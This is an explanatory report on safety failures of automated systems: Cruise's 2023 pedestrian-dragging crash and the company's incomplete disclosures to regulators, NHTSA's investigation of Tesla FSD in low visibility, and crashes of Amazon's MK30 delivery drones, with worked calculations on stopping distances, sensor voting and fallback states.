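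On 2 October the subsystem got the location of the impact wrong. It inferred which side of the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects that the sensors had tracked just beforehand. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar barely detected her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, so the subsystem placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact called for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane nearest the kerb and stops.

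The car was already in that lane. It drove on because its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. If the map had been right, the car should have stayed still even after misjudging the impact.

Exponent argues that the failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the car's decision to move. Cruise's software treated anything the car hit, other than a vehicle or other large object, as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists. The car therefore began the pullover after a collision that its software treated as one with a person. This suggests a mistake in the design as well as in the sensing, because a person struck by the side of a car may be lying next to its wheels. Moving off would have been risky even if the subsystem had been right that the impact was to the side.

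If the software mistook a side impact for a frontal one, the car would block a lane until somebody dealt with it, but the opposite mistake could make it drag a person along the road. Cruise let the car's response depend on one uncertain estimate of the impact's location, and the car waited only a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving off again. Meanwhile, its left side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person.

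Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning a system can work as designed and still be unable to handle a situation. Backup equipment does not help much with this kind of problem, because a second computer with the same rules would probably have done the same thing.

The car stopped dragging the woman because of a safeguard meant for mechanical faults. Cruise ranked degraded states from 1, a harmless fault that let the car finish its shift, to 5, a total loss of the main driving function that required a quick stop in the lane. As the woman's body held the car back, one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. This put the car into a degraded state and it slowed to a stop, although the software had not recognised what was obstructing it. Without this safeguard, the pullover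 could have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres).

The car may already have reached a minimal risk condition, as SAE International defines it, when it first stopped. It then drove on to find a better place to stop, which added to the pedestrian's injuries. Bryant Walker Smith proposes that a vehicle should be expected to leave the active lanes if it can, but this would need an exception for a car that may have someone underneath it.

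The recall covered the driving software in 950 vehicles. Cruise reported that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It had already installed the update in test cars with safety drivers and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before service resumed. The filing describes the remedy only as an update to the Collision Detection Subsystem, so it is unclear whether Cruise changed the rule for moving after any collision with a person or only improved the estimate of where the impact was. Changing the rule would protect people in many situations that the sensors misread, while improving the estimate would protect them only if the new estimate was right.

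### Koopman's remedy: wait before moving

Koopman would not let a car move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. In practice, he proposes a short wait for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one of the contractors saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps.

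A car waiting in traffic is itself a hazard, and Cruise had been under pressure on this point. San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to such criticism, though the investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. Since December 2022, NHTSA had also been investigating Cruise's cars for braking too hard. That inquiry later led to a recall, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking may cause a close-following driver to run into the car.

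The two risks can be set against each other. Let p be the probability that a person is under or against the car, H the additional harm if the car then moves, and q the probability that a remote assistant notices the person in time. Let r be the expected harm for each second that the car stands in the lane, and T the length of the wait in seconds. Waiting is the better choice if

q × p × H > r × T.

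On a city street after a collision with a pedestrian, the left side is large and the right side is fairly small. At San Francisco's limit of 25 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 7 m/s² stops in about 26 metres, compared with 147 metres at motorway speed. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, about 17 will come up behind the car during a one-minute wait, and their drivers will usually have time to stop. A one-minute wait also obstructs the street much less than the long blockages that residents and firefighters had complained about. In the conditions of 2 October, Koopman's remedy is clearly better than moving at once.

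On a motorway, staying in place after a collision can be more dangerous than moving. After a glancing collision between two cars at 120 km/h, a person is unlikely to be trapped under either car, and every second in the lane is dangerous. A rule that required the car to wait for a remote assistant after any collision could cause a second, worse crash. The rule should probably depend on the road and on what the car may have hit, with a strong presumption against moving if it may have hit a person.

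The value of waiting also depends on q, and Cruise's record on this is not reassuring. Although the remote staff had seen the collision, Cruise's incident team first classed it as minor because, according to Quinn Emanuel, remote assistance had described it that way. The company raised the classification two hours later. Neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have called the emergency services, but a bystander did about two minutes after the crash. An assistant who believed that the collision was minor might have approved the pullover. Koopman therefore wants firm procedures for these staff, including an immediate call to emergency services whenever they suspect an injury. He also argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early. A safety driver would have felt the impact and could have got out to look, but a service with one in every car would not be driverless.

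### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues on the company chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed NHTSA and the DMV later that morning. Cruise planned to show both agencies a 45-second video of the whole sequence and let it "speak for itself". In those meetings, nobody from Cruise told either agency that the car had dragged her.

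The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full video over a poor internet connection, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks it more likely that the full video was played, but calls the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise should have described the dragging in words. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the same video that afternoon without connection problems, and they noticed the car's movement after the first stop and asked about it.

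Some attendees of the DMV meeting recalled a brief mention that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition". Cruise used the same phrase on 19 October in written answers to the Public Utilities Commission, stating that the car had tried to reach such a condition by pulling out of the lane. Cruise attached the full video but did not mention in its answers that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The phrase describes the software's intended outcome, and a reader could easily find it reassuring.

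Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. It told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and kept repeating this after its senior managers knew it was wrong. Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, misjudgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone intended to mislead them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

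### The defect and the loss of trust

Cruise's engineers and safety staff had asked on 3 October whether the company should ground the fleet until its cars could better detect pedestrians close to or underneath them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

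Cruise's overall record was a weak argument for keeping its cars in service. By Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. Those miles provided some evidence of how often the cars hit people but almost none of what they did afterwards, because there were hardly any such cases. In this case the response had failed badly, and every driverless Cruise car used the same subsystem. Koopman thinks the company should have taken the whole fleet out of service immediately.

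Service continued for three more weeks. On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for the suspension. Two concern the danger posed by the vehicles, the third is that Cruise misrepresented safety information, and the fourth is an act or omission by the company that made its testing an unreasonable risk. According to the order on the testing permit, the omission was that Cruise did not disclose the pullover, which kept the department from assessing the cars properly and in time.

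Koopman suspects that the DMV was reacting more to having been misled than to the crash. The timing partly supports this. The department received the full video on 13 October and told Cruise three days later that it had been misled, but it waited until 24 October to declare that public safety required an immediate suspension. The conditions for getting the permits back are evidence against it. Of the eight that Quinn Emanuel lists, five concern the cause of the crash, the danger and the changes to the cars, procedures or training, and two concern Cruise's failure to provide complete information. The defect alone was probably enough to justify a suspension. The concealment gave the DMV a reason to doubt what Cruise said about the defect, which made it harder to leave the cars on the road while the company worked on a fix.

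The DMV had already taken a milder measure in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise complied. This reduced the number of cars that could hit somebody but did not change what each car would do after hitting them. California did not give the department formal powers to impose narrower restrictions until later.

The suspension applied only in California. Two days later, on 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other market and gave two explanations. It told NHTSA by email that the pause was unrelated to any new incident and was meant to help it earn public trust. In the recall notice, filed a week later, it said the pause gave it time to assess and address the underlying risk. Both may be true, since Cruise had finished a three-week review of the defect on 23 October. But its engineers had proposed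 grounding the fleet over the same defect on 3 October, and management agreed to a pause only after the company lost its permits in California.

Vogt resigned in November. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise dismissed nine executives, cancelled its expansion plans and laid off 24% of its employees. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. The cars returned to the road with safety drivers on 14 May 2024, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

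General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed carrying passengers without a safety driver. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and moved the work to automated and assisted driving for private cars. By then Cruise had a software fix for the pullover, but had gone more than a year without driverless service.

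## Tesla and poor visibility: a system that must notice its own degradation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 driver assistance, despite its name. It steers, brakes and accelerates on most kinds of road, but a driver has to supervise it. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. Unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, which detected a collision but responded badly, FSD detected the impairment too late or not at all in the crashes that NHTSA is studying.

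The worst of these crashes happened in Rimrock, Arizona, on 28 November 2023. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using FSD hit her at high speed and killed her. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road, according to Carscoops.

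NHTSA began with a preliminary evaluation of four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. It closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The same day, it opened an engineering analysis, which Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the final step before a recall. The opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents for study.

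In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes are few for a fleet of this size, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. No one outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for poor visibility without knowing how far the cars drove in it. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by model and driving mode, but those figures would not separate miles driven in fog from those driven in clear conditions.

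That request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight answers, including those on individual crashes and driver alerts, from 12 August to 23 September. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

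### How a car can tell that it sees badly

The simplest checks are on the sensor. A computer can recognise that a camera has stopped sending images, keeps sending the same one or has overheated. But a camera facing a low sun may have no fault to detect. NHTSA's investigation excludes conditions that the car can correct by itself, such as rain with its wipers, darkness with its headlights and some bright light by adjusting the exposure.

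Software can also measure image quality. Fog lowers contrast and blurs edges, while glare drives pixels to their maximum value. But an average over the whole image can easily miss a problem in the part that matters. A car 1.8 metres wide and 100 metres away takes up about one degree of the camera's view. A patch of glare five degrees across would hide it but cover less than 2% of an image 50 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. The software therefore has to concentrate its check on the road ahead.

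A more useful measure is how far the camera can see. In even fog, the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the road around it shrinks with distance x as

D = D₀e^(−σx),

where D₀ is the difference close up and σ expresses how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light still gets through, which is about 3/σ. If the markings 50 metres ahead retain 22% of their close-up difference, σ is about 0.03 per metre and visibility is about 100 metres. The car can compare that with the distance it needs to stop. The method fails if snow covers the markings, and it gives little notice of a dust cloud that begins abruptly.

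Cars with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings. Automotive radar uses wavelengths of about 4 millimetres, far larger than fog droplets or most dust, and sunlight does not blind it. If the radar tracks an object where the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong, which is a reason for caution even before the car can identify which. Tesla began giving up this check in mid-2021, as it moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It introduced its degradation detection system as part of the same change.

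Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued at the time that cameras are more precise than radar and that engineers have to decide which to trust when the two disagree. He had a point, because radar reflections from bridges and signs can make a car brake unnecessarily. But a disagreement is still informative, even if the camera is usually right. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone proves little.

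A car with only cameras can still compare each image with earlier ones. A vehicle that was 60 metres ahead a moment ago cannot have vanished, so if the system loses track of it, that is a reason to suspect the cameras. This check could help where FSD lost track of the vehicle in front, but not where it never detected one.

### Why the software can be confident and wrong

FSD relies on neural networks, whose confidence reflects what was usually true of similar images in training. Most stretches of lane are empty, so a network can assign high confidence to a lane being clear even when the image contains almost no information about that lane.

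Suppose that a stationary vehicle blocks the lane in 1 of every 1,000 images. The network detects a fraction d of these vehicles and never reports one that is not there. If it detects nothing, the probability that a vehicle is there anyway is

P = 0.001(1 − d) / [0.001(1 − d) + 0.999].

In clear air, with d at 99%, P is about 1 in 100,000. In glare, with d at 10%, P is about 1 in 1,100. The danger is about ninety times greater in glare, yet in both cases the network can correctly be more than 99.9% confident that the lane is empty. A monitor that raises a fault when confidence drops below 95% would not raise one in either case. It would need to track d, the chance that the network would detect a vehicle if there were one, which an ordinary confidence score does not provide.

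Tesla appears to have built separate detectors for poor visibility. In its letter, NHTSA names two, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many of their training images showed fog, glare or dust, and how often each detector was right or wrong. A learned detector can have the same weakness as the network it monitors. If its training included few dust clouds, it may classify one as clear air.

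The detector's threshold is also hard to set. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1 minute of every 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Drivers would then get about ten false alarms for every real one and would soon stop paying attention to them. If the car braked at each alarm, it would surprise the drivers behind. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked what Tesla did from April 2023 onwards to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real cases.

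### Two seconds of warning

When FSD detects that it cannot see well enough, it needs the driver to act. There must be enough time for the system to detect the poor visibility, decide what to do and alert the driver, and then for the driver to react and the car to brake. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the system's part of this time separately, including how long FSD takes to detect an obscurity after it comes into view and how long it takes to disengage after an alert.

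If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, a warning two seconds before it would hit the vehicle leaves the driver 60 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and braking to a standstill at 7 m/s² takes another 64. The driver therefore needs about 109 metres and hits the vehicle at about 95 km/h. The table shows how the result depends on reaction time.

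| Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Warning needed | Impact speed after a 2-second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 94 m | 3.1 s | 79 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 109 m | 3.6 s | 95 km/h |
| 2.5 s | 139 m | 4.6 s | 108 km/h |
| 5.0 s | 214 m | 7.1 s | 108 km/h |

The same warning helps much more if the vehicle ahead is moving. If it is travelling steadily at 20 m/s, the gap two seconds before a collision is only 20 metres, but the driver needs to slow by just 10 m/s. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would need a gap of about 22 metres to do this, and so would nearly avoid the collision. Stopped traffic and people on foot, as in Arizona, are harder to avoid.

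A system that waits until it detects the hazard therefore usually acts too late. It should warn the driver when visibility drops, before any hazard appears, and it can slow down without waiting for the driver. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes five seconds and 125 metres. At 20 m/s, the same driver needs about 59 metres to stop, so a warning at the original distance of 60 metres, now three seconds from the hazard, would be just enough. If the system instead disengages at once, the driver takes over at full speed. NHTSA has asked whether FSD brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement.

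A Level 3 system under UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. Level 2 systems have no such allowance because the driver is supposed to be watching the road, ready to brake without an alert. But people supervise poorly when a system rarely needs them, which Digital Trends calls automation complacency. It cites a crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had neither confirmed that FSD was active nor linked the crash to poor visibility.

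The alert must also be hard to miss. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, is more likely to miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have wanted to reduce nuisance warnings. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on safety.

Even an attentive driver may not see much better than the cameras. A person can lower the sun visor, or guess from brake lights further ahead that traffic has stopped, but thick fog hides the road from the driver and the cameras. Handing over control in such fog gives the car a more cautious driver at best. Slowing down helps whether the person or the system is driving.

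### Tesla's position and its changes

Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to a news report reposted by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group. Tesla's owner's manuals also tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On this view, a driver watching the road will notice glare or fog without an alert.

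Tesla's advertising makes this harder to defend. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla claims that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". In another, Musk responds to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to take over when visibility drops. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already raised a related concern in a message to Tesla, objecting to a function that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers, who may be unable to supervise it (Topka, 2025).

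Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the death in Arizona and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the software works from the camera's raw measurements of light, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it could not recover detail from pixels that have already reached their maximum value, or from objects hidden by dense fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and an assessment of whether the capability would have helped in each crash.

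Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to selected customers in November 2026. The release notes list better speed handling in bad weather, but *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (Teslarati, 2026) shows that they also list less strict driver monitoring in the settings for faster driving. At higher speeds, a car travels farther during each second of inattention, so the second change works against the first.

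Tesla's broader defence is its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Even if the comparison is fair, it averages over all weather, so a system could do very well on clear days and still be worse than a human driver in fog. The FSD figure is also for the system and its supervising driver together.

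### When nobody is at the wheel

According to Electrek (2026), Tesla began offering Robotaxi rides without a supervising driver in Austin, Texas, on 22 January 2026, using the same FSD software. Its Cybercab, which typically has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers there in September. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the conditions in which the car operates.

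An alert is no use in such a car, so the software has to recognise poor visibility and respond by itself, first by slowing down. If it can detect obstacles up to 60 metres ahead, takes half a second to respond and plans to brake at 4 m/s², the car must drive no faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h) to be able to stop within that distance. Driving at this reduced speed is a degraded mode, and it is safe only if the 60-metre estimate is right. In some designs a separate monitor would hand control to a simpler backup controller, but that controller also needs information about what is ahead.

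Stopping altogether is risky too. A car that cannot detect the shoulder may have to stop in its lane, and drivers approaching from behind at 30 m/s with 60 metres of visibility could not stop in time. Remote assistance helps less than usual in fog, because the remote assistant sees the road through the car's own cameras.

The operator can avoid some of these conditions by limiting trips. It can use the sun's position and each road's direction to calculate where glare will be worst. Weather services can often forecast fog, but patchy fog and sudden dust are much harder to predict.

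Crash statistics from supervised cars are a poor guide to how driverless ones will perform in low visibility. When the sun hides the road and the driver brakes, no crash follows, so the statistics do not show that FSD failed to detect the loss of visibility. To estimate the risk without a driver, Tesla would have to count how often people took over in glare, fog or dust, and work out what the car would have done if they had not.

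## Amazon's delivery drones: safe states for a vehicle that cannot stop

A drone stays in the air only while its propellers or wings produce lift. Switching everything off is a safe response for many machines, but it makes a drone fall. A car that loses power rolls to a halt and can wait on the road for help, whereas a drone has to fly to its lasting safe state, which is on the ground with the propellers stopped.

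Amazon's Prime Air delivery drone, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers and then flies on its wings. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* gives its limits as a 5-pound (2.3 kg) package, a service radius of about 7.5 miles (12 km) and a height of 400 feet (122 m). It drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m) and does not normally land at a customer's home. An *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists the drone's maximum weight as 82 pounds (37 kg). If an MK30 lost all lift at 200 feet (61 m), it would hit the ground 3.5 seconds later at roughly 125 km/h, ignoring air resistance.

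### From hovering to falling

Engineers usually rank a drone's fallback responses, ending with a last resort.

| Response | What the drone needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | Working motors, a known position and height, spare battery | The battery runs down while the fault remains |
| Return to base | Navigation, and enough battery for the distance and the wind | A faulty drone flies on over people |
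| Land at a prepared site | Navigation, and enough battery to reach a site on its map | Somebody is standing or has parked there |
| Land at once | Control of its descent, and sensors that can find clear ground | People, vehicles or wires underneath |
| Terminate the flight | A cut-off that works even if the main computer has failed | The drone falls, with or without a parachute |

The options lower in the table need less working equipment on the drone, but their outcomes depend more on what is below it. Termination is mainly for a drone that is about to leave its permitted area and might reach a crowd or an airport.

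The radio link to the operator can also fail. An autonomous drone can fly without it, but nobody can then correct its course, so engineers program a lost-link procedure before take-off. Typically, the drone hovers or keeps flying for a set time in case the link returns, then heads for base if it has enough battery. Otherwise it goes to the nearest prepared site. If it also cannot determine its position, it lands where it is. The procedure has to be predictable because other pilots need to know where the drone will go.

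The drone has enough battery to return if

B ≥ P_c × d / (v − w) + P_h × t + R,

where B is the energy left, P_c the power it uses in cruise, d the distance, v its airspeed and w the headwind. P_h is the power it uses to hover, t the time it needs to land, and R a reserve. At 30 m/s, about the MK30's cruising speed, a drone 12 km from base needs 400 seconds in still air but 600 seconds against a headwind of 10 m/s, so the cruise uses half as much energy again. Hovering also takes far more power than flying on wings. A drone near the edge of its range may therefore have to stop waiting for a signal almost at once.

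Amazon's version of landing at once is the "safe contingent landing". FLYING describes it as a response to unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic and, rarely, to multiple system failures. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and scans for a clear spot to land.

Amazon tested this response at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it struck the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

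### Two drones that shut down in the air

Two months earlier, on 16 December 2024, two MK30s had crashed at the same range within four minutes of each other. The fullest account is Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. The first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m), it cut power to all six propellers. The second did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

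According to NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, the drones estimated their height with lidar, and faulty readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors. A recent software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

The NTSB's official finding is narrower. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of an NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. It mentions neither rain nor lidar. According to FLYING, the NTSB's final report shows no rain in the area that day, but Bloomberg reported that the drones flew through light rain.

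The evidence therefore supports the update, the wrong height and the shutdown well, but the rain is less certain. The weather entry may not settle whether it rained. For the February crash, the NTSB used an airport observation made 20 minutes afterwards, and if it did something similar in December, it could have missed a passing drizzle. Drone News Africa also cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon had connected the software fault with light rain.

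Rain could plausibly have this effect. A laser pulse takes about 440 nanoseconds to travel to the ground and back from 66 metres, but only about 3 nanoseconds to travel to a raindrop half a metre below the sensor and back. Software normally has to discard such early reflections. If an update let some through, the ground would appear to be just under the drone. The NTSB did not specify in its finding what the update changed, so this is only one possible mechanism.

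Stopping the motors is right after a landing, because the MK30's exposed propellers can injure anyone nearby, but doing so at 66 metres destroys the drone. Cruise's car in San Francisco had a similar weakness, since its choice between staying still and pulling over depended on one uncertain estimate of where the impact was.

To recover from a fall, a drone would also have had to restart its propellers within about two seconds, even if it stayed level and the propellers could produce one and a half times its weight in thrust.

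### What a pair of switches would have added

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches (metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground). According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but engineers often remove parts to save cost and weight, and Amazon had given up on landing in customers' gardens.

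Suppose that during a descent the lidar falsely indicates a landing with probability p, and each switch does so independently with probability q. With a two-out-of-three vote, the probability of a false landing is

P = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × q².

If rain makes the lidar wrong every time, p is 1, and a drone that relies on lidar alone will always shut down in the air. If q is 1 in 10,000, the drone with switches will shut down in the air about once in 5,000 descents. The switches help because rain does not affect them the same way. Two more lidars with the same software would probably have failed together, as the lidars on two separate drones did that morning.

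Squat switches do not prevent a false landing detection if the software can register a landing without them. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a similar failure in an uncrewed prototype air taxi from Aurora Flight Sciences, which crashed in Manassas, Virginia, in June 2019. The aircraft had squat switches, but its software registered a landing if either the switches closed or the accelerometers recorded a jolt. Vibration in the airframe exceeded the threshold for a jolt, and the software idled the eight lift motors in flight. The aircraft also had a radar altimeter, which would have shown that it was still flying, but the software did not use it to detect the ground in that test.

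Requiring every sensor to agree would make a false detection of landing very unlikely, but it would leave the propellers spinning on the ground whenever one switch jammed. A vote among the sensors is a compromise between these errors. Another option is to let a coarse sensor block the shutdown. An air-pressure sensor cannot reliably distinguish a height of one metre from zero, but it can easily distinguish 66 metres from zero.

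Amazon disputes that the old switches would have prevented the crashes and called it irresponsible to assume so. It told Bloomberg that it now combines several sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but declined to describe how. This could work as well as the switches if the inputs fail for different reasons, but outsiders cannot check that without the design.

### A pause of nearly three months

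Amazon continued customer deliveries for a month after the December crashes, then voluntarily stopped them on 17 January 2025. In a statement that Drone News Africa reproduces, Amazon said the Oregon crashes were not the primary reason. It said service would resume once it had completed its updates and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved them.

Amazon said it paused deliveries because dust around its Phoenix-area base could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to inaccurate altitude data. The FAA approved updates, including changes to altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries restarted in April.

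Dust and rain are similar explanations, because both can put small particles between the lidar and the ground. If the drones delivering to customers had the same weakness, Amazon should arguably have stopped deliveries in December. However, FLYING describes the Oregon flights as tests of a software upgrade, so the delivery drones may not yet have been running it. The condition for restarting was sound in any case, because it directly concerned the suspected defect and Amazon could not lift the pause on its judgement alone.

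### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the official record on a research website, the crew found no obstructions in its morning scan at about 6:58. Construction workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49, before the midday scan was due.

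The boom reached about 197 feet (60 m), and the drone's planned height was about 200 feet (61 m). Away from airports, US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA only of cranes taller than 200 feet, so this crane may not have been in any database that Amazon could consult.

The first drone's data end about 150 feet (46 m) before the crane, a distance it would cover in 1.5 seconds, and show no turn or descent to avoid it. The second drone took off at 9:56, more than seven minutes after the first stopped recording. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) records that it descended from about 200 to 60 feet in its last four seconds and lost contact just beyond the crane, which suggests it was already falling after the impact. Both batteries caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

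A simple fleet rule could have saved the second drone: if a drone stops transmitting unexpectedly, no others launch on that route until somebody knows why. The NTSB's factual account does not specify when Amazon's staff learned of the first collision.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on 2 October and planned to resume the next day (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, Reuters). The company said it had found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, and added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, thought that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to a systemic problem.

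The pilots' association has the better argument. Amazon designed the MK30 to respond to unexpected obstacles in flight, but neither drone avoided a large one in clear weather. More frequent scans would shorten the time a new crane goes unnoticed. With scans at seven and noon, a crane that goes up at a random time between them stands for two and a half hours on average before the next scan. Hourly scans would cut the average to half an hour, which is still long enough for several flights.

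### Wires above the garden

Two later accidents began with cables above customers' gardens. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an overhead internet cable as it rose from a garden after a delivery. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* reports that the drone came down under control and that Amazon insisted, "This was not a crash." The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB did not.

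A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. The strike knocked off a propeller, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. The drone wobbled out of control and came down on a neighbour's garage, slightly damaging the roof. It also became entangled in power lines, according to the FAA's preliminary report, which Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes. Nobody was hurt. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

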